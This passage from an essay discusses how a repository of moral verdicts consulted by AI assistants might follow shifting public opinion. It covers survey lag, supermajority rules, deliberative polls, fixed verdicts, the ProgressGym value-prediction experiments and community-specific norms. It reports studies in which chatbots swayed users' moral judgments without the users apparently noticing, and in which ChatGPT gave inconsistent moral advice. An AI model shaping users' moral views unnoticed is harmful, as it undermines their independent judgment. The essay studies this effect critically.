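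Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. They may be right, but it seems nobody asked participants directly. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently than their views on how immoral the acts were. A maintainer could therefore find a different amount of AI influence depending on whether a survey asked about punishment or immorality.

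Earlier experiments found that chatbots can influence people without having a consistent position. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who pay less attention may be harder to influence. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. It didn't influence every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. Someone who finds drug use disgusting may therefore be hard for a lenient chatbot to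 persuade.

The influence also appears to wear off. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, robot advisers swayed people's moral choices as effectively as human advisers, but people often went back towards their original preferences when they heard different advice. Most people who use a chatbot also talk to friends and relatives who disagree with it. The influence would be more worrying if those friends had consulted a chatbot that learned the same outdated verdicts.

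For a repository, the danger is that new surveys partly measure the repository's own effect. Suppose people's answers give a weight of 1 − *c* to what they would have thought without AI, and a weight of *c* to the stored figure, which an assistant has told them. Putting these answers into the running average reduces the effective update rate from *r* to *r*(1 − *c*). The lag behind people's independent opinion then grows from *v*/*r* to

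*v* / [*r*(1 − *c*)].

With *v* = 1, *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.25, the lag grows from 1.7 points to 2.2. The increase is small, but the panel can't detect it. Because the surveys have fallen behind too, the gap between them and the stored figure is still *v*/*r*, as it would be if AI had no influence. At *c* = 0.8, the lag would be 8.3 points and the panel's records would look the same.

Asking survey participants how often they discuss moral questions with a chatbot would help a little, but people who do so probably differ from people who don't in other ways. A better test would be to pay a random group to go without moral advice from chatbots for a while and compare their verdicts with everyone else's. Since Lyu and Teng both found effects after two weeks, the break would have to be considerably longer.

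### Guarding against noise and passing moods

Many systems need a single answer, "acceptable" or "wrong", rather than a percentage. When opinion is almost evenly split, a small survey error can reverse that answer. Suppose 52% of people consider the parent's conduct wrong every year, and surveys have the same three-point error as before. About one survey in four will show a majority for "acceptable" by chance. A panel that reversed the verdict after any such survey would almost certainly do so mistakenly at least once in 20 annual surveys.

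The panel could reverse the verdict only after three surveys in a row pointed the other way. The chance of a mistaken reversal in 20 years would then fall to about one in five, but a real change in opinion would take at least two years longer to reach the repository. The surveys should also be months apart and preferably come from different organisations, since a badly worded question will give the same misleading result every time.

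Persistence tests are less effective at screening out temporary moods, because some moods last longer than any reasonable waiting period. Support for legal cannabis fell between 1977 and 1985, so a panel that waited three years could still have treated the fall as lasting. A verdict based on that fall would have described opinion in 1985 correctly but predicted opinion in 2000 poorly, so whether it was a mistake depends on what the verdict was for.

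A supermajority rule changes a verdict only when support for the change reaches a threshold above half, such as 55%. With that threshold and surveys as accurate as those above, a panel would hardly ever reverse a verdict that 52% of people still supported. But if support for the change rises by one percentage point a year, the old verdict stays in place for five years after most people have rejected it. With a two-thirds threshold, the delay is about 17 years. Such a delay may be reasonable for a forum's rules, which members rely on, but it is hard to defend for a statement about what people think.

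Supermajority rules also favor whichever verdict came first. Suppose two repositories have a two-thirds rule, one with a verdict from 2001 and the other starting today, and 60% of people now accept the parent's conduct. The older repository will still list the conduct as "wrong" while the new one lists it as "acceptable", although both represent the same public. A system that can give a percentage instead avoids this problem, because "60% of people accept this" needs no threshold.

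Another safeguard is to ask people who have had time to think. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up a 2019 event at which more than 500 randomly selected American voters spent a few days discussing five national issues. About a year later, the participants differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. That doesn't show that a moral verdict would last as long, so a maintainer would need to ask a panel about the cannabis case again after a year to find out whether its verdict had held.

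Deliberation could also reduce the influence of chatbots, since participants hear several sides from other people, but it could equally increase that influence if participants use a chatbot to prepare. A panel of several hundred people is also expensive, so a repository could afford one for a few disputed cases but not for thousands of rules about everyday matters such as blenders and wedding invitations.

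A maintainer might also try to tell a passing shift in opinion from a lasting one by looking at the arguments on each side. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues start from the idea that arguments about harm and fairness appeal to both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. A position with better support from harm and fairness arguments should therefore become more popular in both groups, and the larger its advantage, the faster this should happen. These predictions held well when the researchers tested them against 44 years of American polling on moral issues.

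This method would have helped with same-sex relations in 2001, when a maintainer could have guessed from the arguments that acceptance would keep rising. It helps less with the parent, because both sides can argue about harm. People who accept her conduct can say that it harms nobody, and people who object can point to edibles within a child's reach. The recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations also came after the period the researchers studied. It could be a temporary interruption or a sign that the pattern has weakened, and it will take several more years of polling to tell which. For now, the method seems better suited to choosing which verdicts to survey again soon than to deciding what those verdicts should be.

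### Present opinion or considered opinion

All these safeguards are based on the assumption that a verdict should eventually follow opinion. People who disagree about how quickly it should follow often also disagree about what the verdict is for.

The simplest position is that a verdict should match what people think now. This suits a parent who wants to know how her neighbours would react, and anyone can check the verdict against a survey. But people's first answers include prejudices and misunderstandings that they would drop after an hour's thought. If half of the people who say using cannabis is wrong mistakenly believe it is still illegal in their state, their answers are a poor guide even to their own values. A defender can reply that the neighbours will react according to what they believe, mistaken or not, and that a system which corrects their opinions is no longer reporting what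 they think.

Others would follow considered opinion, the view people would hold with good information and time to reflect. This deals with the mistake about the law and filters out moods better than any running average. But after a weekend of briefings, a panel's members no longer resemble the public they came from, so their verdict describes what almost nobody outside the panel thinks. Whoever writes the briefings also strongly influences the result. The organisers can publish the briefings, let opposing sides approve them, and report how opinions changed as well as the final opinions. These steps make bias easier to find, though they don't settle how much reflection is enough.

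A repository can store public opinion and the judgment of an informed panel as separate entries, such as 48% acceptance among the public and 61% in the panel. A large gap suggests that public opinion might move if more people had the panel's information. A chatbot that has to give one answer should choose between the figures based on what the user asked. The first figure answers "Will people mind?", and the second is closer to answering "Is there a good reason not to?"

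### Verdicts that opinion cannot change

Some verdicts arguably shouldn't follow public opinion at all. Exempting the verdict on torture from expiry, for example, requires a reason other than public opinion. One possible reason is that the verdict was never a report of opinion, so a change in opinion gives no grounds for revising it.

But people in every period have held convictions they thought beyond question. If Americans had drawn up a list of permanent verdicts in the 1950s, they might well have condemned same-sex relations, and the people harmed would have had no way to get that verdict removed. Supporters of fixed verdicts can answer that the list should be limited to a few acts with clear victims, such as torture and slavery, which would have excluded private conduct between adults. Mistakenly labeling an act with clear victims "acceptable" also does far more harm than mistakenly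 labeling it "wrong".

Tomašev and colleagues' extension of the model gives another reason to keep the list short. They added a fixed set of values, chosen by the developer, that influences every assistant. Suppose two groups never meet and their circumstances favour opposite values, at +1 and −1, while the developer's values are at 0. If the assistants weigh the fixed values as heavily as their users' own, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the default settings. Each group has moved halfway towards the developer's position, although nobody persuaded anyone. That shift would be welcome on torture but a loss on evening cannabis use, where two communities may reasonably differ.

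Maintainers should keep a record of what people think even about a fixed verdict. If support for it collapses, the system will be giving an answer that most users reject, and the maintainers should be ready to explain why it still gives that answer.

### Predicting moral progress

A more ambitious proposal is to get ahead of opinion. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that a system which only follows current values tends to reinforce them, including their mistakes. A system trained on the preferences of slaveholders would have helped to defend slavery. They wanted AI systems to learn from history how morality improves and to apply that pattern to the present.

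They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century, and trained two language models on each century's text to stand in for the people of that time. A set of 5,104 questions placed each model on 19 dimensions, covering moral choices, values and views of the world. The researchers then set three tasks for an AI system that moves through the nine centuries in order:

- follow the stand-ins' values as they change
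- come as close as possible to the values of later centuries
- interact with the stand-ins, which learn from its answers, without holding back their historical development.

They compared two approaches. The simpler one retrained the system on each new century's preferences. The other extended the trend from earlier centuries and trained the system on the predicted preferences. They tested each approach with two common training methods: RLHF, which first trains a separate model to score answers, and DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the best score for each combination, and higher is better.

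| Task | Retraining, RLHF | Predicting, RLHF | Retraining, DPO | Predicting, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow values | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Anticipate later values | 23.3 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Interact without holding back change | 38.6 | failed | 36.7 | 39.0 |

A system that made no predictions scored highest at anticipating later values, but only by a tiny margin. Prediction improved results with RLHF, but plain retraining with DPO did better still. On the third task, prediction with DPO scored highest by a small margin. Prediction with RLHF damaged the system's ability to follow instructions so badly that the test couldn't finish.

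Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They found that the stand-ins could reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree, and the text came overwhelmingly from English sources. Because the experiment moved one century at a time, it gives little evidence on whether a maintainer could predict the next five years of opinion on cannabis. Its framework has lasted better than its scores, and *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Qiu's formal description to define the problem of changing human values, which it lists among the field's core problems.

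The second and third tasks reward resemblance to later centuries, so they treat whatever came later as better. Someone who calls the abolition of slavery progress presumably means more than that it happened later. Qiu and colleagues call their approach neutral about the direction of progress, which is true in that they didn't specify which values should win. But if Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations kept falling for a century, a system scored this way would earn points for predicting the fall.

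One reply is that a prediction can be useful without being a standard of right and wrong. For example, it can help set a verdict's expiry date. Predictions also matter more for decisions with long-lasting consequences. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values will change should weigh her past, present and expected future values together when she chooses. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to have children, but it has much less bearing on a parent's everyday decisions.

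### Expecting no agreement

Both considered opinion and moral prediction seem to assume that people's values have something to move towards. Leibo and colleagues (2025), whose work Tomašev and colleagues cite, reject that assumption. They doubt that people would come to share one set of values even with unlimited time and information, and they treat deep disagreement as permanent. They think people live together peacefully because of conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, and that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting.

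A repository built on this view would store separate verdicts on the parent for different communities, such as a parenting forum, a strict religious congregation and a clinic that treats drug dependence. Each verdict would follow opinion in its own community, at a rate that suited that community. Separate verdicts would also allow for views that diverge, since a shift in one community needn't change the verdicts for the others.

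Someone could object that following local norms leaves people unprotected from their own communities. If a congregation approves of beating children, a system that follows its norms would tell a teenager whose parents beat her that they had done nothing wrong. Leibo and colleagues allow for shared rules against extreme acts, which they defend as practical conditions for living together rather than timeless truths. A rule against beating children would resolve this example, but someone would still have to decide which acts are extreme, and that reopens the argument over fixed verdicts.

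Separate verdicts for each community also aren't enough when members of different communities have a dispute. If the parent and her former husband come from different communities and disagree about whether the children should stay with her, a court can't apply both norms. Under this approach, the system should tell each of them how the other's community sees the matter and leave the decision to the judge.
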